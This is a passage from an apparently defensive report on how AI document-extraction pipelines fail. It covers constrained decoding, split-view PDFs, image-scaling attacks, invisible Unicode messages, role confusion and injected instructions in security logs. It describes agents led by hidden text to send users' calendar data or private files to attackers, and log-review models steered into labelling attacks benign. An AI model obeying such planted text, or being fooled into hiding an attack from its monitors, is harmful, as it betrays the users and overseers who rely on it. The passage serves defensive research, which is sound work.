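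Models can also omit data without an obvious error. For example, a model's output for a contract can be valid even if it is missing half the payment schedule. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 business documents and found that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9% on those over 50 pages. On long documents, systems lost accuracy mostly by dropping whole records from lists.

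A reviewer could catch these errors by tracing each value back to the page, but the general-purpose models in that study returned no source locations by default. Even the best specialised product scored 46.4% on returning both the correct value and its correct location on the page. That product belongs to LlamaIndex, which published the benchmark, so the low score is unlikely to reflect bias against it.

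### The argument that AI security is a LangSec problem

von Hippel and Miyazono approach the question from the other end, starting with what a model sends to other software. Their argument has five premises.

1. Most software cannot act on free prose, so developers have models return structured outputs or call tools, such as a database query, through commands in a fixed format.
2. Another program has to parse those outputs and commands. Developers usually build its parser piecemeal and run it alongside the main application, without isolation.
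3. An outsider who influences the prompt may influence the output, so the parser cannot assume anything about the text it receives.
4. As output formats grow more complicated, so do their parsers, and complicated parsers tend to contain weird machines that an attacker can program.
5. Developers cannot rely on training a model to act as people intend, or on people reviewing everything it produces, because the volume and complexity of its output will keep growing.

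Von Hippel and Miyazono conclude that developers should formally define acceptable output and have software check every output against that definition. They classify the security of these systems as a LangSec problem because LangSec is the study of how to do this.

Their evidence for the first premise is usage figures from Maitai, a company that hosts models and routes requests to them. Its customers used structured outputs in 21.2% of requests and tool calls in 32.7%, with little overlap, so roughly half of requests used one of the two features. These figures come from one provider and may not be typical, but the premise hardly needs more support. Sun Finance's seven fields and Elastic's verdict line are also structured outputs.

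They also surveyed five founders of start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. Four used structured outputs or similar restricted formats, one had built a custom parser, and four had security concerns. Von Hippel recruited the founders through a private network he could access because Y Combinator also backs his company. He and Miyazono call the results anecdotal. A survey this small can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is.

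The claim about human review has the weakest evidence. None of the five founders let AI change production systems on its own, but the paper describes another founder whose software automatically merged a model's repairs once they passed a test. Practice elsewhere is also mixed, as ING and Elastic show.

The conclusion holds for a malformed record or a forbidden database command, because software can recognise either, but not for a well-formed date that never appeared on the bill. That date belongs to the output language, so a correct parser should accept it. The argument therefore covers the model's output much better than its reading of the input.

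### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

Developers can prevent many malformed outputs with constrained decoding, which restricts the model's choice of tokens while it writes. Suppose the bank wants a record with one field, such as {"issued":"2026-05-04"}. Software converts the required format into a set of states, and each state determines what may come next. Generation then goes as follows.

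1. At the start, the only permitted text is the opening bracket, the field name and the punctuation before the date. The software gives every other token a probability of zero.
2. The next four characters must be digits. The model can write "2026" but not "May" or "unknown".
3. Only a hyphen may follow.
4. The next two characters must be a month from 01 to 12. The model chooses "05".
5. After another hyphen, the model chooses a day from 01 to 31.
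6. The software permits only the closing quotation mark and bracket, and then the end of the output.

In terms of the earlier formula, each token *i* gets a value *m*ᵢ, which is 1 if the format allows the token at that point and 0 if it doesn't. The model then picks the token with probability

*p*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ *m*ⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose that when the model is about to write the month, the token "May" has a score of 3, "05" has 2 and "04" has 1, with a temperature of 1. Without the restriction, the model writes "May" in 67% of runs, "05" in 24% and "04" in 9%. The format rules out "May", which leaves "05" with 73% and "04" with 27%. The restriction removes the badly formatted answer, but "05" is still e (about 2.7) times as likely as "04", so if the supplier meant 5 April, the model is still more likely to write the wrong month.

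This format also has no option for "null" or "unreadable", so the model has to output a date even if it would otherwise have reported the smudge. A developer can add an option to leave the field empty, but it only helps if the model selects it.

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states the guarantee precisely. If the software applies a grammar *G* exactly, every completed output belongs to L(*G*). There is no guarantee that the model will finish the record or that its contents will be correct. Writing *M*(*w*) for the model's completed output on input *w*, the guarantee is

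*M*(*w*) ∈ L(*G*) for every *w*.

The condition places no restriction on *w*, because *G* is a grammar only for the output and the input still has no grammar. A blank page and a genuine bill both lead to a well-formed date, so the bank cannot learn anything about the file from the form of the date.

Experiments show the same gap between form and content. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks each. Without constrained decoding, four models followed the required format 78.6 to 92.9% of the time, and the fifth always did. With it, all five reached 100%. Accuracy also improved, because some models had found the right price but written it as text instead of a number. Constrained decoding could not supply missing content. In a task that called for a web search and then an email, one model requested only the search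 under every condition. Another requested both and received full marks for the format and required fields, even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Constrained decoding may not improve accuracy when a model's output is already in the correct format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it changed the accuracy of tool calls by 0.0 percentage points for Llama and Mistral models that already wrote valid calls.

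Larger models also follow the format more reliably than they get the values right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts into records. GPT-5.4 followed the format in 99.3% of cases, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right, and only 46.9% of its records were entirely right. The best accuracy of any model was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text extracted from page images by OCR, and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. These figures overstate how often a model's errors would mislead a bank, because the scoring was strict. "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American", and a list in the wrong order also lost marks. But in one example of a real error, a model described someone as an "American country music artist" when the source text supported only "country music artist".

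### Why the next program needs its own parser

The validation code should parse the model's record strictly, even if the model's provider promises a valid format. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a study of constrained-decoding software, distinguishes between accepting a developer's format and enforcing it exactly, and software can accept a format without fully enforcing it. Von Hippel and Miyazono add that some providers' JSON features guarantee only well-formed JSON, not the fields a developer asked for. A model may also reach its length limit before finishing a record.

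A strict parser can also reject an impossible date such as 31 February, or a record with two entries called "address", instead of leaving the next program to pick one. It can limit the length of every field and refuse fields that nobody requested. Free-text fields need particular care, because a format that accepts any text will accept a database command. Von Hippel and Miyazono cite attacks in which software executed whatever database query a model wrote. They want such software to accept only queries from a small, safe sublanguage.

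Clear error messages from a parser also let the developer send a failed record back to the model for repair. This works well for a missing bracket. It is riskier when the parser has rejected an empty date, because the developer is then asking the model again for a value that may not be on the page. An employee should handle that case.

### Restricting what agents can send each other

*CBCL*, the language for messages between AI agents, gives an example of a complete recogniser for a format that the designer controls. The language has eight core message types, including "tell", "ask" and "reply". Agents can define new types, but only as templates that translate into existing ones. A template may not refer to itself, directly or through other templates, and it may not redefine a core type. Each set of new types must stay within fixed limits, such as 64 levels of nesting and 8,192 characters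 of expanded text.

O'Connor used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the parser accepts exactly the messages in the grammar, that the processing pipeline ends with either a result or an error for every input, and that new message types stay within the deterministic context-free limit. Checking a simple message takes under 400 nanoseconds on a laptop-class processor.

The bank's extraction model could send its results in such a language, and the receiving program could reject every malformed message. But if the message gave a bill's date as 4 May instead of 5 April, the parser would still accept it. *CBCL* guarantees safe syntax and leaves agreement about meaning to the agents. Its templates also cannot add up the lines of an invoice or compare one field with a checksum of others, so those checks belong in ordinary code. Designers can still use restricted messages as a security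 barrier between components, although the original document remains irregular.

### Documents that never had a grammar

One objection is that the comparison with a recogniser is unfair. No program has ever had a grammar for photographs, contracts or electricity bills, which is why organisations use models. If the bank insisted on a recogniser, it would have to reject every bill or go back to manual data entry.

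This is a good reason to use a model for extraction, but it doesn't make the extracted record equivalent to parsed input. Later software can rely on the structure of a message that a recogniser has accepted, whereas a model's record establishes only that a model produced those values after reading some file. The bank can use the record to fill in a form or find the relevant page, and seek other evidence before it opens the account. How much evidence it needs depends on the decision, since a wrong value matters less in a search index than in a payment.

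### Human clerks as readers

It may seem inconsistent to demand a grammar from a model, since banks long trusted clerks, who have no formal specification either. Clerks correct spelling without noticing, misread digits and interpret the same instructions differently. Even careful work contains mistakes. Singh and colleagues had people write the correct answers for their benchmark and a model cross-check them, but their samples suggested that about 3% of the text records still contained errors.

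The comparison does show that a reader whose behavior is unspecified can be part of a safe process. But banks built controls around clerks, such as a second signature for large payments, and a bank that replaces the clerk with a model still needs them. Some risks also grow. A quirk in the model affects every application the bank processes, rather than the files on one clerk's desk. An outsider with access to the same model can test documents on it privately and submit only one that works, which is much harder to do with an unknown employee. A clerk who is unsure about the date 04/05/2026 can also phone the customer, but a model in an extraction pipeline can ask only if a developer has built a way to do so.

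None of this shows that clerks are more accurate. Lee and colleagues compared models with OCR software and did not test people on the same pages. A bank would need to compare models with clerks on its own documents.

### Fewer errors than the old software

A model may also be worth using because it makes fewer mistakes. On the Uruguayan pages, Qwen 3.6 had a median character error rate of 1.72%, compared with 11.86% for Tesseract, which is a large improvement for someone who wants to search an archive.

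Qwen's mean error rate was 11.17%, slightly higher than the 10.23% of docTR, a traditional OCR system, because Qwen occasionally failed badly on a page. A bank also needs to know how many errors pass its checks. As a hypothetical example, suppose the old software gets 10% of fields wrong and the checks catch 90% of those errors, leaving 1% of fields wrong and undetected. If a model gets only 3% of fields wrong, but its errors look plausible and the checks catch a third of them, the undetected share rises to 2%. A bank can measure its actual rates by comparing a sample of accepted records with the original documents.

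Gardella and colleagues recommend scoring names, dates and identifiers separately, because getting one person's name wrong barely affects a character error rate. They also suspect that traditional OCR and multimodal models make errors in different places, though they say this needs more testing. If so, a bank could run both and have an employee check any critical field on which they disagree. This would help mainly with accidental errors, because an error rate measured on ordinary customers' bills doesn't predict the error rate when an applicant chooses a document to cause an error.

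## Documents that show a person one text and the model another

A document can cause an error even if the model accurately reads the text it receives. Suppose a supplier sends a finance department a contract as a PDF. The page on the screen shows a 60-day payment term, but the text that software extracts from the file contains a 10-day term. The model copies "10 days" into its record, and the payment system pays seven weeks early.

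A split-view document is a file whose displayed page differs from its extracted text. The difference arises in the ingestion stack, the software that turns a file into the text or images a model receives. Users rarely see what that software produces.

### Why a PDF has two paths

A PDF contains instructions for drawing a page, which specify fonts, character codes and positions. A viewer displays the page by painting the shape that the font assigns to each code, and it can do this without identifying the letter that the shape represents. Software that extracts text has to identify the letter, and it uses other information in the file to do so.

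The PDF standard, ISO 32000, treats displaying text and extracting it as separate tasks. Its clause on *Extraction of Text Content* distinguishes the "information content" of text from its "rendered appearance". A font may include a table that translates its codes into standard characters. If it doesn't, extraction software tries other methods, and if they all fail, it may choose a character itself. A PDF can also attach replacement text to a passage, which extraction software uses instead of the characters on the page.

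This design is useful because typesetters often draw "fi" as one joined shape, and a search for "final" works only if the file records that the shape stands for two letters. Replacement text also helps blind people who use screen readers. But Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the standard does not require the two paths to produce the same text. The standard predates language models and was not designed for systems in which a person approves the displayed page and a program acts on the extracted text.

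Developers of PDF software have found it hard to ensure that a page's copied text matches what it displays. PDFium, the PDF engine in Chrome, used to ignore some replacement text if the current font lacked the characters. In *Current font need not contain part of ActualText*, a note on removing this check, its developers speculate that the check was meant to stop phishing that relied on a mismatch between the two. They removed it because attackers could easily get round it and it broke legitimate documents.

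The order of the text can also differ. Each drawing instruction has its own coordinates, so the page looks the same whatever order the instructions come in. Software that extracts text in file order may return it scrambled. *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* (2025) used this effect to give scrambled text to programs that detect AI-written text, while the pages still looked normal.

### Semantic integrity

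Liu and Ming define the property that a pipeline needs if people are to rely on the displayed page. Let V(*D*) be the set of claims that a person can see in document *D*, and let X*ₑ*(*D*) be the set of claims in the text that extractor *e* produces. A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it would change the result of the task. Semantic integrity then has two parts:

- Soundness: X*ₑ*(*D*) contains no material claim that is absent from V(*D*) or contradicts it.
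- Completeness: X*ₑ*(*D*) omits no claim in V(*D*) whose absence would change the result.

If *M* is the set of claims that are material to the task, the two conditions together amount to

X*ₑ*(*D*) ∩ *M* = V(*D*) ∩ *M*.

The text extracted from the supplier's contract is neither sound nor complete, because it adds a 10-day term and omits the 60-day one. An extraction that kept the 60-day term but added a late fee that isn't on the page would be complete but unsound, and one that only omitted a discount would be sound but incomplete.

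Semantic integrity is defined by claims, so a different line break does no harm. Which claims matter depends on the task. The supplier's address may not matter for finding the payment date, but it matters for a fraud check. Somebody has to decide which differences are important, so a program can't test semantic integrity just by checking that two strings match.

A split view can also hide text from the model. Suppose a customer's lawyer asks a model whether a contract departs from the usual terms. The extracted text contains the usual liability clause, while the displayed page contains a much harsher one. The model correctly reports that the clause it received is standard, and the customer signs the contract with the harsher clause.

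### Twenty-five gaps in four families

Liu and Ming searched for split views systematically. They started from a machine-readable version of the PDF standard and used a language model to suggest places where programs might interpret a file differently. They turned the suggestions into 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF software. In 72 groups, the programs extracted different text. Merging groups with the same cause and discarding those without a stable displayed page left 25 confirmed "extraction gaps" in four families.

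| Family | Gaps | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The file declares a text for visible characters that differs from what those characters show |
| Hidden semantic injection | 11 | Extraction returns a passage that a person cannot see on the page |
| Reading-order split | 3 | Every word is visible, but extraction returns the words in a different order |
| Font-decoding split | 8 | Information about a font is missing or ambiguous, and the software recovers the wrong characters |

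Only one of the four families hides a passage. The other three, which contain 14 gaps in total, use fully visible text, so a filter that removes invisible text doesn't stop them. For example, a change in reading order could attach the right amounts in a payment schedule to the wrong dates.

Liu and Ming first tested 16 PDF processing stacks with one-page files containing meaningless markers. Ten of the stacks could both display a page and extract its text, so Liu and Ming compared what each one displayed with what it extracted. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches, at 9 of 25, and PDFium had the most, at 22. The other six stacks only prepare text for later software, and they passed on the wrong text for 10 to 20 gaps. Every gap worked on at least one stack. Some programs, including Acrobat, produced errors or no text for certain files. Liu and Ming recorded those failures separately, so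 a low count doesn't always mean that a program is safe.

They then tested seven commercial AI services through their official programming interfaces (APIs), using the most capable suitable model each offered in March 2026. The new test files were short, realistic documents, and the prompts asked for a summary or the answer to a question. The false content was ordinary claims and answers. For the attack to succeed, the model only had to treat the extracted text as the document, not obey a hidden instruction.

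Each service was exposed to between 12 and 21 of the 25 gaps. Liu and Ming counted a service as exposed to a gap if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. That criterion is generous, but of the 169 combinations of gap, service and task that succeeded at all, 161 succeeded at least eight times in ten. In 1,260 control runs on the same documents without the gaps, no model produced the false content.

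### Why the same model can be safe in one product and exposed in another

Liu and Ming ran the same tests through each vendor's web chat product. The table shows how many of the 25 gaps were exposed.

| Model | API | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |

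The two Qwen tests used different models, but the other rows compare the same nominal model, so their differences must come largely from the software around it. Three Anthropic models of very different ability were exposed to the same 15 gaps through the API, which suggests they share an ingestion stack. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 gaps through OpenAI's API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Replacing the model is an unreliable remedy. GPT-5.5 was exposed to 18 gaps, three fewer than GPT-5.4. The three that were eliminated all involved hidden text with abnormal size or placement, while the overrides and font problems remained. Running a model on the company's own computers doesn't remove the problem either. Two popular desktop applications, Ollama and LM Studio, put the wrong text into the model's prompt for 16 and 17 gaps, respectively.

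Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 gaps in documents of one, 40 and 80 pages, but 21 of them worked when Liu and Ming padded the documents to 120 pages and put the attack on the last page. This suggests that the service reads images of the pages in shorter files and switches to extracted text for long ones, probably to save money. It gives the user no sign of the change. A law firm that tested the service only on short contracts would have found it safe, and could then have uploaded a long contract on which the attack could work.

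A bank should therefore test the exact product it will use, with files as long as its real ones, and repeat the tests after updates. Liu and Ming's test files can also help identify an unknown ingestion stack, because one four-page file produced a different set of outputs on each of the 16 stacks. If a commercial service's internal software is unknown, the outputs indicate its type of behaviour but not the particular program or version. An outsider who can upload files and see the results could learn the same thing.

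### What a reviewer can and cannot see

An employee who looks only at the displayed page sees an ordinary contract. Even if the employee checks the file before uploading it, the model may receive a different text from the one they approved.

Seeing the model's record next to the page helps the employee check simple fields. The employee may notice that the record gives 10 days and the page gives 60, but will naturally assume that the model misread the number, and will correct the field without suspecting the supplier or checking the rest of the file.

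Review works less well when the model gives a judgement, such as "no unusual terms", because the employee can't check it against a single line on the page. They would have to read the whole contract, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

The reviewer needs to see the text that the model received, next to the page it came from. Copying text out of a PDF viewer does not reliably show this, because the viewer has its own extractor. Acrobat might return the displayed words while the AI service extracts something else.

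### Filters and trained detectors

Some document-processing systems try to remove hidden text. OpenDataLoader, an extraction tool that advertises filters against prompt injection, blocked several kinds of hidden text in Liu and Ming's tests but let most of the others through. Kimi's service largely dropped hidden paragraphs but often passed on short hidden fragments inside a visible line, which are enough to change an account number in a bank's documents.

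Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that looks for suspicious structures in a PDF without displaying the page. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per file. It recognised all 25 gaps, but the researchers wrote its rules for those gaps, so this is weak evidence that it would recognise new ones. The scanner also reported a high-confidence font problem in 6.81% of 4,722 academic papers, and all 30 of the flagged papers that the researchers inspected were harmless. They recommend using it to choose files that need a closer look, not to reject files automatically.

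A trained detector could learn from examples instead. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built a benchmark of 29,322 PDFs from 4,983 base documents. Of these PDFs, 9,774 contain hidden instructions and 19,548 are harmless. The researchers matched many of the harmless files to a malicious one from the same base document, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognising how they generated the files.

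They measured performance with the F1 score. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the detector flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best credible detector used both the PDF's structure and its extracted text. It found 971 of the 973 malicious files in a test set of 2,919 and flagged 78 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.960.

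A detector that used only the words in the extracted text scored perfectly. But an audit found that it relied partly on markers and stock phrases that the researchers' software had added to the malicious files. A real attacker would have no reason to include them, so Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't count the score as evidence of detection.

The other detectors did much worse. PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for malicious instructions, scored 0.390 on the extracted text and found only a quarter of the malicious files. Two models that used only the PDF's structure scored 0.502 and 0.651. The weaker one was barely better than flagging every file, which would have scored 0.5 because a third of the test files were malicious. Structure and text together seem much more informative than structure alone.

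A score of 0.960 may still be too low for routine use, because the detector wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files. If a bank received 10,000 files, ten of them malicious, that rate would produce about 400 false alarms. The real rate could be lower, because the benchmark deliberately includes harmless files that resemble malicious ones, or higher, because all the documents are synthetic and one page long.

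The detector also performed poorly on some methods of hiding text that were absent from its training data. For one of them, it gave the malicious file a higher score than its harmless partner in only 42.4% of pairs, worse than guessing. The benchmark did not include attackers who adapt to the detector. It also does not cover the supplier's contract, where the false text is an ordinary payment term and contains no instruction.

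### Comparing the displayed page with the extracted text

A more direct defence is for the ingestion stack to render each page as an image, run OCR on the image, and compare the result with the extracted text. This check doesn't require knowing how someone made the two texts differ.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) is a tool of this kind. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble known hidden prompts. For each one, it finds the part of the page where the passage should appear, runs OCR on that area, and reports any words that OCR can't find.

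Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted for a machine-learning conference, and it raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.092%. It also detected all 113 real documents in a separate collection of files with hidden prompts, mostly CVs and academic papers. That result is limited evidence of the tool's ability to detect hidden prompts, because Murray found most of those files by searching the web for well-known phrases, some of which were also in the tool's list. The conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in some accepted papers, but the tool found none. The authors may have removed them by then, or the tool may have missed them.

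The comparison works on any text, but Murray's tool applies it only to passages that look like prompts, so it would not check a changed payment term. The comparison also ignores word order, so it could miss the error if extraction rearranged the amounts and dates in a payment schedule.

A bank could compare every word on every page, but this takes longer. In Liu and Ming's tests, rendering and OCR took more than 20 seconds per academic paper, while their scanner took less than 0.3 seconds. Murray's tool averaged 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop. A one-page electricity bill should take much less time, and even 20 seconds is short compared with a manual review. The delay matters more to a service that processes long files for millions of users.

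Accuracy is a harder problem than cost. OCR software can misread a digit, so some legitimate documents will appear to have two different texts. The bank could ignore small differences, but then it would miss a change from 60 days to 10, and if it investigates every difference, employees will spend much of their time on smudges and unusual fonts.

One way around this is to compare only the values that affect the decision. The finance department could extract the payment term separately from the PDF's text and the page image, and send the contract to an employee if the two differ. This focuses the checking on fields where a difference would cost money, but it wouldn't catch a hidden claim elsewhere in the contract that influenced a summary. It fits Liu and Ming's advice that a pipeline should identify legitimate differences and block the rest until someone has checked them.

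The bank could instead discard the extracted text and give the model only page images. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against split-view PDFs, provided the service does it for every file regardless of length. The model can still misread the image or follow instructions that appear in it. The image can also change before it reaches the model.

### Images that change when software resizes them

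AI services often shrink large images to save computing time. Shrinking combines many pixels into one, and an attacker can choose the original pixels so that the smaller image shows something different. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits made images that looked harmless at full size but revealed text when several Google products and one other AI service shrank them. In one demonstration, the text caused an AI tool to send a user's calendar data to an attacker, which the tool's settings let it do without asking the user.

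One of the products still showed the user the full-size image, so the user couldn't see what the model had received. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a service must alter an image, it should show the user the altered version.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how the amount of shrinking affects an attack's success. They made 300 images of 512 by 512 pixels and tested them on four commercial models. An attack counted as successful if the model reported the hidden text in the shrunken image but not in the original. The average success rate was 58.75% when the images were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 by 128, and 5.60% at 336 by 336.

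This attack works best when images are shrunk to 64 pixels across, but a document pipeline is unlikely to use that size because an electricity bill would be unreadable. The lower success rates at other sizes don't put an upper limit on what a well-informed attacker can do, because Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know how the target service resized images. Trail of Bits worked that out for each service and designed its images accordingly.

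Comparing views of an image also helps detect these attacks. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads an image at several sizes and rejects it if text appears only in the small versions. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 clean images. When the researchers adapted their attack to the detector, it still reduced the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. The detector has to read every image ten times. Ordinary processing such as blurring or compression made almost no difference to the attack.

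Shrinking can also remove information. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, constructed pairs of images that look different and have opposite correct answers to the same yes-or-no question, but become identical, bit for bit, after resizing. If the model answers "yes" to one image with probability *p*, it must do the same for the other. Its average accuracy on the pair is therefore

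(*p* + (1 − *p*)) / 2 = 1/2.

A better model or a longer chain of reasoning can't improve on this, because the difference never reaches the model. Under Liu and Ming's definition, the input is incomplete. The researchers could construct such pairs for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations they examined, and proved that their method could not work for the other three. The pairs show that asking a model to look at the same image again may be pointless. The pipeline has to supply a new image, such as a higher-resolution close-up of the relevant part. Because the pairs are artificial, they don't measure how often resizing removes a decisive detail from real documents.

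### Characters that people cannot see

Plain text can also contain characters that the model receives but a person can't see. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, includes some with no visible shape. A person looking at a web form or log entry that contains them sees nothing unusual.

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, collected 8,308 outputs to test whether five models would read and follow messages written in such characters. Each test asked a simple question with a visible correct answer and included a hidden message that called for a different one. The most susceptible model gave the hidden answer in 16.9% of tests with a hidden message when it couldn't run code. This rose to 71.2% when it could, because it could write a short program to decode the characters.

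Most of those tests also included a hint in the developer's instructions that hidden text was present. An outsider who controls only a document can't normally add such a hint. Without it, no model gave the hidden answer in more than 1.1% of tests when it couldn't run code, or about 11% when it could. In these tests, such messages therefore posed little risk to a model that only extracted fields, and more to an agent that could run code.

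Software can delete invisible characters before the model sees them, but several Indian scripts need some of them to join letters correctly, and some emoji also depend on them. Graves recommends removing the specific characters and patterns that carry hidden messages. The bank can be stricter with fields such as passport numbers, which need only letters and digits. The validation code can reject any other character there, but applying the same rule to names would damage those of some honest customers.

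## Instructions hidden in the data being checked

How an attacker hides text in a document is separate from what a model does with that text. Suppose a bank accepts only bills from the last three months, and an applicant's electricity bill is five months old. The applicant could forge the date, make the model misread it, or tell the model what to write, and each of these requires a different defence.

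### False data, misreadings and instructions

If the applicant edits the PDF to show a recent date, the model will accurately copy that date into its record, as a clerk would. A better model wouldn't help, because the bank needs evidence from a source other than the bill, such as the electricity company. In Liu and Ming's split-view attacks, the models also accurately reported the false text that the extraction software gave them.

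The applicant could instead alter the image slightly so that a person still reads the true date but the model doesn't. This causes an error, but the applicant can't necessarily control what the model outputs.

In a prompt injection, an applicant might add a sentence to a bill that asks the model to record a recent date. The true date is still on the page, and the model may have read it correctly. Deleting the added sentence would change the model's answer but not the facts on the bill.

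Liu and Lao (2026) found in *VisInject* that altering an image often changed a model's reply but rarely inserted the attacker's chosen phrase. They added faint noise to photos and screenshots to make four open models include the phrase in their replies, and compared 6,615 pairs of replies to clean and altered images. The replies differed in 66.4% of pairs, and a language model rated the change as substantial or complete in 46.6%. Only 50 replies (0.756%) contained anything related to the chosen phrase, and only two contained the phrase itself. BLIP-2's reply did not change in any of its 2,205 pairs, so the other three models' replies changed almost every time.

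The attack success rate would therefore be 66% if every changed reply counted as a success, but less than 1% if only the attacker's intended result counted. The right measure depends on what the attacker needs. A random wrong date is unlikely to fall within the last three months, so the applicant with the old bill needs to control which date the model reports. An applicant whose name is on a fraud list might benefit from almost any misreading of the name.

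These results don't show that documents are safe from this kind of attack. The few injections that worked mostly used images that resembled screenshots or documents, which are what a bank receives. Liu and Lao combined two existing techniques, and the second partly erased the phrase that the first had encoded. A technique designed for documents might succeed more often.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

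Suppose the bank's software looks up customers in a database by surname. If it sends a fixed command and whatever the applicant typed as a single piece of text, certain punctuation in the surname can end the name early. The database then reads the remaining characters as part of the command, a problem called SQL injection.

A parameterised query prevents this by fixing the structure of the command before the data arrives.

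1. The bank's software sends the database a command with an empty slot for the surname.
2. The database parses the command and builds its parse tree, with the slot as a single leaf.
3. The software sends the surname separately.
4. The database puts the surname in the slot as a plain string and runs the command without parsing it again.

Let *q* be the command and *x* the surname. In the unsafe version, the database computes parse(*q* + *x*), so *x* can change the structure of the result. In the safe version, it computes parse(*q*), which is the same for every *x*, so the programmer doesn't have to predict what an attacker might type.

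A language model has no step at which *q* becomes a fixed structure. It produces an output *y* with probability

*p*(*y* | *q*, *x*),

which it computes from the developer's instructions *q* and the bill *x* as one sequence of tokens. Developers can't require that *x* have no influence on *y*, because the date is supposed to come from *x*. They want the bill to determine the values in the record without changing the task.

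Developers can't list every dangerous input. Software can check input for the few characters that have a special meaning in a database command, but an English instruction has no fixed form. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

Legitimate documents also contain instructions, such as a contract's requirement that the buyer pay within 60 days or an electricity bill's request that the customer quote a reference number. The model has to report these instructions without carrying them out. But when a user asks it to fill in a form, the user does want it to follow the printed notes. Whether a sentence is an injection therefore depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, which may not be clear from its wording.

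Structured output fixes the record's format in advance, much as a parameterised query fixes the command, but the applicant's text can still determine which date the model enters.

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". On this view, developers should reduce the chance of an attack and limit what a successful one can do.

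### How models judge who wrote a text

The nearest equivalent to the database's slot is the role tag. Before a model receives a prompt, software wraps each part in tags that show whether it came from the developer, the user, an outside source such as a web page, or the model itself. AI companies train their models to prioritize instructions from developers and users over anything in outside material. Outsiders can't normally write the tags, so the tags are accurate, but they protect the bank only if the model treats each part according to its tag.

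Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models also infer who wrote a text from its style, and that style often outweighs the tag. The researchers took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in each of five role tags, and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. For a token *t* with internal state *h*ₜ, it estimates a probability for each role, such as

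userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ).

They then applied this measure to messages from 200 real conversations, using four open models. When they put the users' messages inside tags for outside material, average userness was 76 to 88%, and the probability of the role the tags indicated never exceeded 20%. In a separate test on one model, text written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning inside reasoning tags, 83% without tags, and 85% inside user tags.

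Userness also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues had an AI agent summarise web pages that contained a command to send a private file to an outsider. The command was the same in all 1,000 attempts, but the text around it came from 212 templates, some of which falsely attributed the command to the user. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest-userness group and 70% in the highest. Userness predicted success even among templates that claimed the same role.

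In another experiment, researchers attacked six models with text that imitated the models' own reasoning. Rephrasing the text in a different style, while keeping the argument the same, cut the attacks' average success rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%), which suggests that the models did not check arguments they treated as their own reasoning.

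A model can resist an injection because it identifies the text as coming from outside, or because the text resembles attacks in its training data. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models rely mainly on resemblance. Such a model may do very well on a benchmark of familiar attacks but fail when an attack is worded in a new way. A model that treats every request to upload a file as suspect will also sometimes refuse the user's own request.

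The internal measurements cover only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so larger models may separate roles better. The paper also weakens the case for writing more instructions, a common remedy, because text near the end of long developer instructions registered less strongly as coming from the developer. Adding more tags made no difference.

### Injected instructions in security logs

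A request that attacks a web server can also carry an instruction for the model that later reviews the server's log. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested how well this works on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

Each test used 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious, with attack text added to one field of each malicious entry. The model had to label each entry, summarise it, or recommend a response. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign, advised taking no action, or wrote a summary that left out the attack, played it down or accepted the injected instruction.

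The study tested four classes of attack against four levels of defence on three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions. The attacks were direct commands to disregard earlier instructions, false claims of authority, text that imitated the structure or output of the analysis system, and commands disguised as encoded data. The first level of defence was a plain prompt. The second marked each field and told the model that its contents were untrusted. The other two kept those markings and added either a keyword filter or a restriction to fixed labels and sentences.

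Commands disguised as encoded data never worked. Direct commands never changed a label and succeeded in at most 15% of cases on the other tasks. The table shows the success rates of the other two classes.

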